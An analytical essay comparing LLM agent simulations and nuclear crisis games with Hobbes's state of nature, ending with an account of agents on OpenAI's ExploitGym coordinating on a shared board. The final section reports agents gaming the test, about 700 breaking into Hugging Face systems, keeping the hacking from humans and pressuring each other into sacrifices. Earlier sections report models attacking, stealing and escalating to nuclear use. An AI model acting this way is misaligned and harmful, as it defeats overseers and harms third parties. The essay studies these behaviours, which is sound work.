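| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami's table gives little support to their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say in their abstract that attack rates passed 80% in the strongest models, but only GPT-4o's did.

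The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the spreads they report fit six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

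Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt called the simulation a game because its aggression had expressed a genuine survival instinct. The wording may instead have led the model to treat the scenario as a different kind of story. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with or without that wording.

The test also leaves out distrust. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit of energy per step, so 20 units last 20 steps. If it immediately kills its neighbour and takes the other's 20 units, it lasts about 40. Killing therefore helps it survive longer even if the neighbour is certain to be harmless. In the first-strike condition, this means s is above 1. "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," one agent wrote to its victim before attacking. This is competition, the first of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, but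 his argument about anticipation depends on the second, distrust.

Masumori and Ikegami also tested whether agents would risk death to follow an instruction. They told agents to fetch a treasure, either along a safe path or through poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe and a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. GPT-4o's refusals look like fear of death, but it may have refused because it saw that it would die before it could fetch the treasure. The obedient agents got only about half as far north through the poison as on the safe path, so they may have died on the way.

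### Attacking the unlike

Hobbes's individuals are dangerous to everyone, while people and states are often hostile mainly to outsiders. *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, by Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, tested this in another version of Sugarscape, with 50 agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherited with small changes, and could see its neighbours' numbers. The agents' instructions explicitly stated that a bigger difference between two agents' numbers makes both more aggressive.

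The difference between two agents' numbers had little effect on whether one attacked the other, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation over 135 runs. Instead, agents attacked neighbours marked close to −1 more often (about 2.0% of opportunities) than those marked close to +1 (about 1.4%), even when the attacker's own number was also negative. Moroni and colleagues suspect that the model associates negative numbers with threat.

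In this design, the agent with more sugar wins a fight, unless a random bonus of less than one unit changes the result, and the loser dies. The bonus is too small for a poor agent to kill a much richer one, and the rules don't let it gather allies, so the weakest can't kill the strongest. Agents don't know how much sugar a neighbour has, yet they attacked more often when they were richer, and attackers won 58.5% of fights. Moroni and colleagues think the agents may somehow estimate their neighbours' strength. But agents know their own reserves, so the pattern could also arise if they attack when they have a lot of sugar, since they would then usually be richer than their victims.

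Moroni and colleagues found that agents attacked in only about 1.2% of the moments when they had someone next to them, and moved away or stayed put in nearly all the others. They describe this aggression as low, but such moments were common enough to produce 4,521 attacks, or about 33 per run. Under the rules, each attack should have ended in a death, and the runs began with 50 agents. At 1.2% per turn, an agent that spends 60 turns beside one neighbour has about an even chance of being attacked by it. A population that is peaceful almost all the time can therefore kill many of its members, so the result fits Hobbes's view of war as a lasting disposition better than the low rate suggests.

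The choice of model matters here too. GPT-4o-mini never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's test of two starving agents, so a more aggressive model might have made this world much more violent. Moroni and colleagues warn that changing the model, prompt or memory length could change the outcome, and that a model may behave differently from one version to the next.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

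The longest of these experiments, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran for 15 days of real time. It took place in a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents have more than 120 tools for moving, talking, remembering and working. They also have tools for stealing, hitting people and committing arson, and they must earn the energy they need to survive. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes as an enterprise AI startup.

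The agents live from the start under laws against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and they can propose others at the town hall. A proposal passes with 70% of the votes, and the software then carries it out, even if that means deleting an agent. But the software doesn't stop agents from breaking the law. The town therefore has a powerful legislature and little policing, which is quite different from having no common power.

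Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents each, with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The company reports the results in *Emergence World*.

| Model | Crimes | What became of the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Still committing crimes at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about 4 days |
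| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within 7 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |

Crime and survival weren't related in any simple way. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. The Gemini and Grok towns both had roughly 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini town lasted almost four times as long. According to NDTV, all ten Gemini agents survived. If so, they lived amid constant crime for two weeks and were either unable or unwilling to kill each other. In the earlier model of copying, agents with many copies might live like this, but the Gemini agents had no copies, so something else must have kept them alive.

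Laws alone didn't bring order either. heise's *Research simulation* notes that the Grok agents passed many laws that nobody obeyed, while the GPT agents passed only two. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI worries that they were rubber-stamping proposals, with hardly any real disagreement. Agents that agree about nearly everything resemble Hobbes's bees, which live together without needing a ruler.

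The mixed town bears most directly on distrust. Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves, but in the mixed town they took up intimidation and theft. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole population, not only of the model. Hobbes's moderate people similarly turn to force because they fear their neighbours. But a language model also tends to continue patterns it sees, so an agent surrounded by thieves might copy them without any fear. To distinguish fear from imitation, someone would have to compare agents that thieves threaten with agents that only watch thieves steal.

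The mixed-model town recorded no new crimes after seven of its agents had died. Emergence AI suggests that mixing models may partly restrain escalation, but the lull is poor evidence for this because the three survivors had few potential victims left.

Emergence AI says that it ran each town several times, and that the numbers varied but the general pattern held. The published figures come from one run of each town, and the company makes no causal claims about the models. Three of the four models are small, cheap versions with names like "Fast", "Flash" and "mini", while Claude Sonnet is mid-sized, so size may explain some of the difference between the makers.

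### Stored food and unequal power

Critics of the domestic analogy would want to know what happens when agents have something to fall back on, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is one of the few experiments to vary this. It extends GovSim, an earlier simulation in which a shared fishery collapses unless agents limit their catch. Five agents can fine each other for catching too much, move fish between members or expel a member.

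The fishery has three levels of scarcity. At the easiest there are plenty of fish for all five agents, at the next there are exactly enough, and at the hardest there are too few, so the group must draw on stored fish, eat less or let someone starve. The agents voiced ethical concerns but still sacrificed both their companions and themselves. How readily they did so depended on the scarcity and on a single sentence of framing. When the group had stored resources, the agents were much less inclined to exile anyone.

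A store of fish, like a buffer, raises the value of waiting, and the agents became more peaceful when they had one. But the store protects against hunger, not against attack. The group also decides whom to expel, and the expelled agent can't retaliate. The result supports the critics' point about self-sufficiency better than their point about surviving an attack.

The original GovSim gave all its agents the same role and the same right to fish, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes. That study looks at cooperation between agents with unequal power, a condition designers have mostly left out. In another simulation, *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the outcome of fights and robberies depends on the two agents' physical ability. A successful blow reduces the victim's health, and each attempt reduces the attacker's. War is then a series of separate actions, as Clausewitz thought it was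 between states.

Sorted by the critics' five reasons, the experiments cover some much better than others.

| Critics' reason | What researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States survive the first blow | Nothing directly; no agent could restart from a backup | None |
| States are unequal | Dai and colleagues: the spread of strength | Little effect |
| States are self-sufficient | Masumori and Ikegami: the supply of energy | Sharing in plenty; killing by three of eight models in famine |
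| | Moroni and colleagues: the supply of sugar | Attacks fell from 4–5% of decisions to 2–3% as sugar increased |
| States have territory | Moroni and colleagues: the size of the grid | Agents died off more slowly on larger grids, but had no land to defend |
| States are few and deal with each other for a long time | Dai and colleagues: memory and numbers | Longer memory led to faster submission; numbers had little effect |

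The first row matters most for this comparison because copying might let agents survive an attack, as states do. The last row fits poorly with the critics' expectation that parties who remember each other will keep the peace through reciprocity. Dai's farmers instead used their memories to work out whom to obey. But their instructions covered when to submit and didn't mention returning favours.

### Are the agents following a script?

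Language models learn from human writing, which includes *Leviathan*, centuries of commentary on it, and many stories about people who run out of food. An agent starving in a simulated village may continue the story as a human author would. If so, the simulations show what people have written about the state of nature, and that writing was already known to be partly Hobbesian.

*Artificial Leviathan* is especially open to this objection because its instructions mention glory, covetousness, violent death and the commonwealth, which are strong hints to a model trained on Hobbes. Masumori and Ikegami avoid such language, but they accept that the behaviour comes from human texts. They think that what people write about decisions and resources reflects survival habits, and that models learn these habits along with the language. They still call the result a survival instinct, but it is a weak one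 if a single sentence about a game might switch it off.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) takes the objection further. It accepts that populations of language models form conventions and communities, but argues that such patterns arise easily. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow four simple rules, produces moving shapes even though no cell wants anything. Cooperation and defection, by contrast, exist only when a party could do better for itself by acting against the group. On this view, language-model agents are "sophisticated but *disinterested*". They have nothing at stake, so they only appear to betray others.

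This argument is strong for simulated villagers, whose hunger exists only as a number in a prompt, but less convincing for agents with real tasks. If a developer trains an agent to finish its work, and losing a machine would prevent that, the agent may protect the machine whether or not anything matters to it. The first-strike condition requires only that agents' behaviour respond to gains and losses.

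There is some evidence that agents do more than follow instructions. *Beyond Static Responses* cites work by Leng and Yuan in which models tended towards fairness and reciprocity without any prompting, and infers that they don't need social scripts. But a model can learn fairness from human texts as easily as it learns robbery, so leaving the script out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the training. Moroni's agents are a better example, since they largely ignored an explicit instruction about whom to hate. But their prejudice against negative numbers looks like a habit of language with no reasoning behind it.

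If the models are reproducing human behaviour from their training text, they do it imperfectly. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a benchmark that compared models with twenty datasets on human behaviour and found only modest agreement, even for the strongest models. The differences between models are also hard to explain by training text alone, because the leading models were presumably all trained on Hobbes, yet Grok's town fell apart and Claude's voted for nearly everything. The developers' later training, which shapes how a model behaves as an assistant, seems a likelier cause of these differences.

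Long's learning agents avoid this problem because they were not trained on text, so their cooperation can't be an imitation of *Leviathan*. But Long wrote the voting rule and the Sovereign into their world, so Hobbes still influenced the simulation through its design.

Even if the simulated agents are only following a script learned from human stories, the script could matter in practice, because operators build working agents on the same models. An agent that has learned to expect treachery might strike first where the facts don't call for it. It is hard to know what would trigger the script. A freight agent rebooking shipments sees nothing that resembles a famine, but the framing effects suggest that small cues can make a large difference.

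An experiment could test whether agents are calculating or repeating a survival story by keeping the story fixed and changing what an attack would do. Suppose two agents run on rival companies' servers, and the researchers tell each that the other has a 30% chance of attacking. In one version each agent runs on a single machine, and in the other it has 20 copies on unrelated machines. Under the earlier model of copying, a frightened agent should strike first when the chance of being attacked is above 10% in the first version, or above 88% in the second. At 30%, it should therefore strike in the first version and wait in the second. An agent repeating a survival story would probably do the same thing in both. The researchers could then retell the situation as a dispute between shops or chess clubs, with the same odds, to see whether the agents' behaviour depends on the numbers or the story.

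## Crisis games that give AI agents the role of states

Two studies from 2026 came close to such an experiment. In one, language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis, sometimes with a deadline. In the other, they played a stripped-down game with no mention of states, and the researcher changed its rules one at a time.

### Leading a nuclear state

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two powers are loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while State Beta has 347 warheads but 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16.

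In each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's next move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which need not match the announcement. Neither sees the other's choice until both have moved. The actions come from an "escalation ladder", an idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Payne's version has 30 steps, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The models see a description of each step, but not the score, from −95 to 1,000, that Payne gives it.

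The side that takes the more severe action usually gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that leads by five points wins outright.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight steps that concede something. When a model took a nuclear step, including a threat, its opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

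The models reached full-scale nuclear war three times but deliberately chose it only once. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and that they caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. Payne reports this too. The post also notes that no model chose tactical nuclear use or anything above it in more than 11% of its choices.

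### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

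GPT-5.2 behaved differently, and got different results, when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won.

A losing side can hold back while turns remain, but at the deadline it gets nothing by waiting, even if its rival also waits. The first-strike condition assumes that waiting beside a peaceful neighbour is worth 1, and a deadline can reduce that to 0 for the losing side. GPT-5.2 may therefore have attacked because it would otherwise lose, without expecting its rival to strike.

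If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios. In two of their four scenarios, Payne told the models that they faced a nuclear first strike or the overthrow of their government, and no open-ended scenario was as threatening. He admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. He says that in early rounds without enforced deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. That would be a cleaner comparison, but he gives no figures.

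The first-strike scenario comes closest to Schelling's problem. Payne told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation, and that the enemy was preparing to launch. The first-strike condition implies that both sides should strike on those terms. Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In its game against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions because its intelligence reports had "significant gaps". Claude in effect judged an attack less likely than the reports indicated, and it went on to win.

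### Payne's realist reading

Payne thinks the open-ended games, in which GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every time, support realist theorists. Kenneth Waltz argued that states with no authority above them must look after themselves, and John Mearsheimer argued that rivals will exploit a state that shows restraint.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the scoring rule gives territory to whichever player escalates further. A player that always takes the milder action will lose under that rule, regardless of how restraint works out for real states.

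Payne also argues against the realists. If material power decided how states behave, models with the same forces should act alike. In the scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never did more than hint at nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 also lost its open-ended games despite holding 57% of the nuclear power, which Payne calls the "Superiority Paradox". He concludes that the character of the players matters more than structure.

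This conclusion depends on what counts as structure. Payne treats the deadline as framing, but in Hobbes's problem, how long the parties expect to deal with each other is part of their situation. On that view, the deadline effect, the largest Payne found, may be structural.

He admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios are a small sample, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they since have. He also takes seriously the objection that the Cold War roles cued the models' behavior. He replies that the models behaved very differently under the same cues, and that each behaved much the same whichever side it played. So the cues didn't determine everything, but they could still explain why all three models used nuclear weapons so readily.

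Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer an explanation similar to the learned scripts suspected in the survival simulations. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, so the texts that models are trained on contain much less about backing down. Panda and Reddie also call it a "category error" to treat games between models as evidence about human conflict, but that objection matters less here because the question is about the agents themselves.

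### The same problem without states

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) addresses each model only as "one agent in a repeated strategic game". In every round, each agent either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks one that does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it does nothing and is attacked. All the agents in a game run on the same model.

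The baseline game has two agents, who can't communicate and don't know how many rounds there will be. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them post messages that both could read. He ran each version 20 times with each of four models, 320 games in all. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war. The figures for single models are calculated from the differences he reports.

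| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Knowing when the game would end had the largest effect. Round ten is the last, so an agent does best to attack then. Each agent can work out that the other will do the same, so holding back in round nine gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Some agents wrote out this reasoning, called backward induction, step by step. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 ended in the first round. Critics of the domestic analogy expect states to keep the peace partly because they will go on meeting, and these agents did stop cooperating once they knew when their meetings would end.

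Weaker models may not reason this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights cooperated more when it was uncertain when the game would end. But in all settings but one, it contributed its usual amount even in an announced final round. Such a model would stay peaceful to the end of a crisis game because it doesn't look ahead.

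Adding a third agent made war more likely, partly because there was one more agent that could attack. GPT-5 Mini kept the peace in a quarter of its two-agent games, as it would if each agent independently attacked half the time. With three such agents, peace would last in only an eighth of games, giving a war rate of 87.5%. The same calculation for all four models gives a war rate of 71%. Chupilkin observed 81.3%, up from 65% in the two-agent baseline, so more than a third of the increase would occur even if no agent became more aggressive. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in two-agent games but did in 30% of those with three.

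In the baseline, 51 wars began in the first round, compared with 33 in the version with messages. One more war began in each version after that. Chupilkin thinks messages reduced war by letting agents build trust, and one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". But agents could read each other's messages only in later rounds, so the difference arose before they had read any. Just knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made the agents more willing to wait, which falls short of a working agreement.

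### What the agents wrote

The agents also recorded private reasons for each choice. In the baseline, GPT-5 explained that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is close to Hobbes's anticipation. Claude Sonnet did nothing "to signal cooperation" and see whether peace would last, and later argued that attacking would trade a continuing series of good outcomes for a single better one. Chupilkin's prompt doesn't specify whether payoffs add up across rounds. Claude Sonnet assumed that they did and GPT-5 apparently didn't, which may account for much of the gap between 0% and 95%.

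Chupilkin sorted these notes by looking for recurring phrases. The share about striking first for safety rose from 27.9% in the baseline to 34.4% with three agents. The share using backward induction rose from 1.2% to 27.3% when the agents knew when the game would end, and the share about trust rose from 5.1% to 14% when they could send messages.

Cooperative reasoning was the most common kind in the baseline, at 50.8% of notes, although most of those games ended in war. This is partly because longer games produce more notes. A game that ends in the first round produces two, while a peaceful one produces 20, so about 84% of the notes came from the 28 peaceful games. Chupilkin also warns that the notes are text generated under instructions and may not show why a model acted as it did.

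### Structure or model

By Chupilkin's figures, the choice of model accounts for about 29% of the variation in whether his games ended in war, and the rules account for about 22%. Without Claude Sonnet, which was unusually peaceful, the model's share falls to 6% and the rules account for 24%. So whether the choice of model matters more than the rules depends on that one model.

Claude Sonnet doesn't seem to be peaceful in general. It was the least warlike player in Chupilkin's abstract game, but in Payne's it threatened strategic nuclear attack in 64% of its games, more often than either rival. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 almost always attacked in Chupilkin's game, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended crises. The model versions differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. Perhaps OpenAI's models hold back when a scenario involves nuclear weapons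 but treat a ranked list of payoffs as a problem to solve.

In an earlier tournament, reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini considered how long the game might last in 94% of its explanations. OpenAI's model kept cooperating even as the expected length of the game shrank, with disastrous results. By contrast, its successor GPT-5 attacked in every one of Chupilkin's games with a known end.

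In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers, a much larger sample, though of single decisions. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 differed by more than chance would explain. But when a model was asked the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so one answer is a poor guide to what the model will do next time.

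### Acting for a state

An agent can act for a state without resembling one. Payne gave his models territory, warheads and armies, and rated Alpha's forces highly "survivable". His rules also let a state absorb repeated attacks, and even an all-out nuclear strike ended the game only if both sides launched one at once or the strike pushed the lead to five points. This ability to survive came from the game, not from the models playing it. So the games can show how a model behaves when its losses are survivable, but not whether a model could survive losses of its own.

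Assigning a model a state's role also brings in beliefs about that state. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may be sound strategy, as the researchers acknowledge, or it may reflect what people write about North Korea. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the parties to the dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing Greenland's right to self-determination brought the escalation rate almost back to its original level.

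If an AI really did decide for a state, the state would still be durable, but it would have a new kind of ruler. Jaede's king might attack to save his own life when his subjects would do better to wait. A model doesn't lose its life when its state falls, so it might wait more patiently. Payne worries instead that models may be less restrained than human leaders, because they may lack the intense fear that he thinks helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis.

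Chupilkin's agents aren't given a state's territory, which makes his game a better guide to agents acting for themselves. But like Payne, he decided in advance what an attack does. It ends the game at once, so nobody can retaliate, recover or notice an attack in time to stop it, and every agent is as vulnerable as Hobbes's sleeping man. Payne's states, by contrast, always survive an attack. Neither researcher varied this within a study, so these games don't test the critics' strongest reason for exempting states, which is that they survive the first blow. Chupilkin could test it with a small change, by letting an agent that is attacked survive half the time and strike back.

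## Records of how AI agents organised themselves outside simulations

In the simulations and crisis games, researchers decided in advance how the agents could meet and what they could do to each other. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents met without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but some noticed signs of the others on a system they all used and began leaving messages there.

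The main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and counted more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July on the agents' message board. The agents used the board to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

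Each agent had its own task, memory and budget, and the budget limited how much it could do before it had to stop. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that completely separate agents had formed large teams, whereas she had expected a few agents acting separately, or perhaps several helpers started by a single agent. OpenAI could have stopped them all, but Fortune (2026) reports that it apparently didn't know about the intrusion until Hugging Face disclosed it. For several days, then, the agents dealt with each other much as they would have with no master.

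### Leaders without force

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are accidentally impossible. The agent posted a request for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. It apparently thought that the others had come up with the idea of messaging independently.

About ten hours after the board began, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit. The founder decided that the newcomer could "take over research" and sent the notes. The newcomer became the board's chief coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others.

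Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a "new boss", but the organisation seems to have been looser. The new boss sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents became leaders when they had something useful to contribute. For example, the agent that made the main advance in the Hugging Face intrusion was soon coordinating much of it.

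In chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes command, which a person obeys because of who gives it, from counsel, which appeals to the benefit of the person who receives it. The assignments look more like counsel, since Wijk and colleagues describe no punishment for refusing one. The successor seems to have had authority because its budget would let it outlast most of the other agents and it knew from its notes what they had already tried. Dai's simulated farmers, by contrast, submitted to whoever kept robbing them.

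### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents shared files and machines that any one agent could spoil for the rest, and they invented rules to prevent this. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposed action, and they called the agent responsible for a particular file or project its "owner". These messages, together with plans and assignments, made up about 6% of all messages that weren't pieces of files.

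Some agents took the rules seriously. In one team, only agent B could change a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. A teammate, D, had a copy, but wondered, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D recalled how another agent had handled a similar case. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody vetoed this. B later thanked D. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a stranger for data. Another agent objected that this would be an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the plan, though the objector had probably taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

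Other agents broke the rules or followed them in name only. One gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when no answer came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold, and blamed a reckless or hostile agent. A third noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to respect it anyway.

As far as the record shows, the July agents often kept these rules without fearing any penalty, which Hobbes would not have expected. But most of them wanted the same thing, so they would rarely have gained much by breaking a hold, and Hobbes worried about agreements that someone has a strong reason to break.

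The agents also treated the board as an authority. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of individual agents for cases where the agent considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, and none of those agents told a human. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the intrusion had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the agents, since none had mentioned a moment when many budgets would run out together, but they don't know what the process was. Nobody can therefore say whether the agents' arrangements would have lasted for weeks or fallen apart.

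The arrangements survived the loss of these leaders. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Any agent could use any name on the board, and another agent worried that an impostor might be doing so "maliciously". An agent coordinating others that day then published a digital key, which let the rest check that later messages came from the same source. Within two and a half hours, 18 more agents had published keys, and by the end of the day the 19 had signed 429 messages.

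These signatures worked like the keys that Arbel and colleagues propose for their A-corps, but no registry or court backed them. They showed that two messages had the same author, but not who that author was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Still, a later group of agents that found the board after 13 July also began signing, so the custom outlasted many of the agents who started it.

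### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task to learn something for the others. The chief coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers among agents near the end of their budgets. One volunteer announced its experiment and never reported back. Others on the board soon declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

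The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have run the experiment, although Wijk and colleagues aren't sure.

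Hobbes would not have held anyone to such a promise if it put his life at stake, because he says in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that nobody can lay down the right to save himself from death. The agents called what a volunteer risked "permadeath", but a volunteer's run would have ended soon anyway, and the volunteer mainly gave up its chance of passing the test.

How generous the volunteer was depends on p, its remaining chance of passing. Suppose its experiment would raise the chance of each of N other agents by d. An agent that cares only about its own result will refuse if p is above zero and be indifferent if p is zero. An agent that counts everyone's results equally will volunteer if N × d is greater than p. With 300 others and a gain of one percentage point each, N × d is 3, so an agent of this kind would volunteer even if it were otherwise certain to pass.

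When p is close to zero, both kinds of agent may volunteer, and the recruiters mostly chose agents whose p was that low. They looked for agents that had little budget left, or that believed the scoring would disqualify them because they had already seen an answer improperly. Most of the sacrifices are therefore weak evidence of altruism. One agent that still had a very large budget had to be persuaded, and agreed on the grounds that "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

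The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment behaved differently. It believed it would probably pass, and it put the risk to its own result at more than 10%. It cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing, though other agents had already taken the risk at its suggestion. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding on the board, and this agent shared its idea freely, but it put its own task first once it had something to lose.

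### How far to trust the account

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the records and could remove confidential information from the text. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They estimate that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the records capture a little over 90% of it.

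Reading the records was the harder problem, as many ran to millions of words. The investigators gave most of this work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so they may have made the agents look kinder or better organised than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been one of the models on the board. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they can't rule it out.

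The investigators' account is good evidence that cooperation was widespread but much poorer evidence that conflict was rare, partly because of what they searched for. They ran twelve searches through all the records, including searches for large joint projects, team structures and agents helping their peers. One covered attempts to delete or change messages, but none looked specifically for agents attacking or deceiving one another. An earlier, open-ended search found examples of conflict, but the investigators give no estimate of how common it was.

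### Why they cooperated

OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident, so outsiders can't rerun the population with one condition changed. The record supports several causes, which probably acted together.

About 95% of the agents in the intrusion were instances of one internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies can have different aims, as in Arbel and colleagues' example of the two flight bookings, but they may understand each other easily. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents grasp messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the reader and the writer were so alike. This similarity can't fully explain the agents' cooperation, since the GPT-5.6 Sol agents cooperated extensively too. But both models came from OpenAI, so this is only weak evidence of how agents from rival developers would get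 on.

The agents also had much the same goal. Many had impossible tasks, and a general way to cheat would help all of them without making anyone else's result worse, so competition, Hobbes's first cause of quarrel, was mostly missing. One agent did consider keeping a method to itself, because the method might stop working if many others used it. One would expect this from an agent that can't share something without loss.

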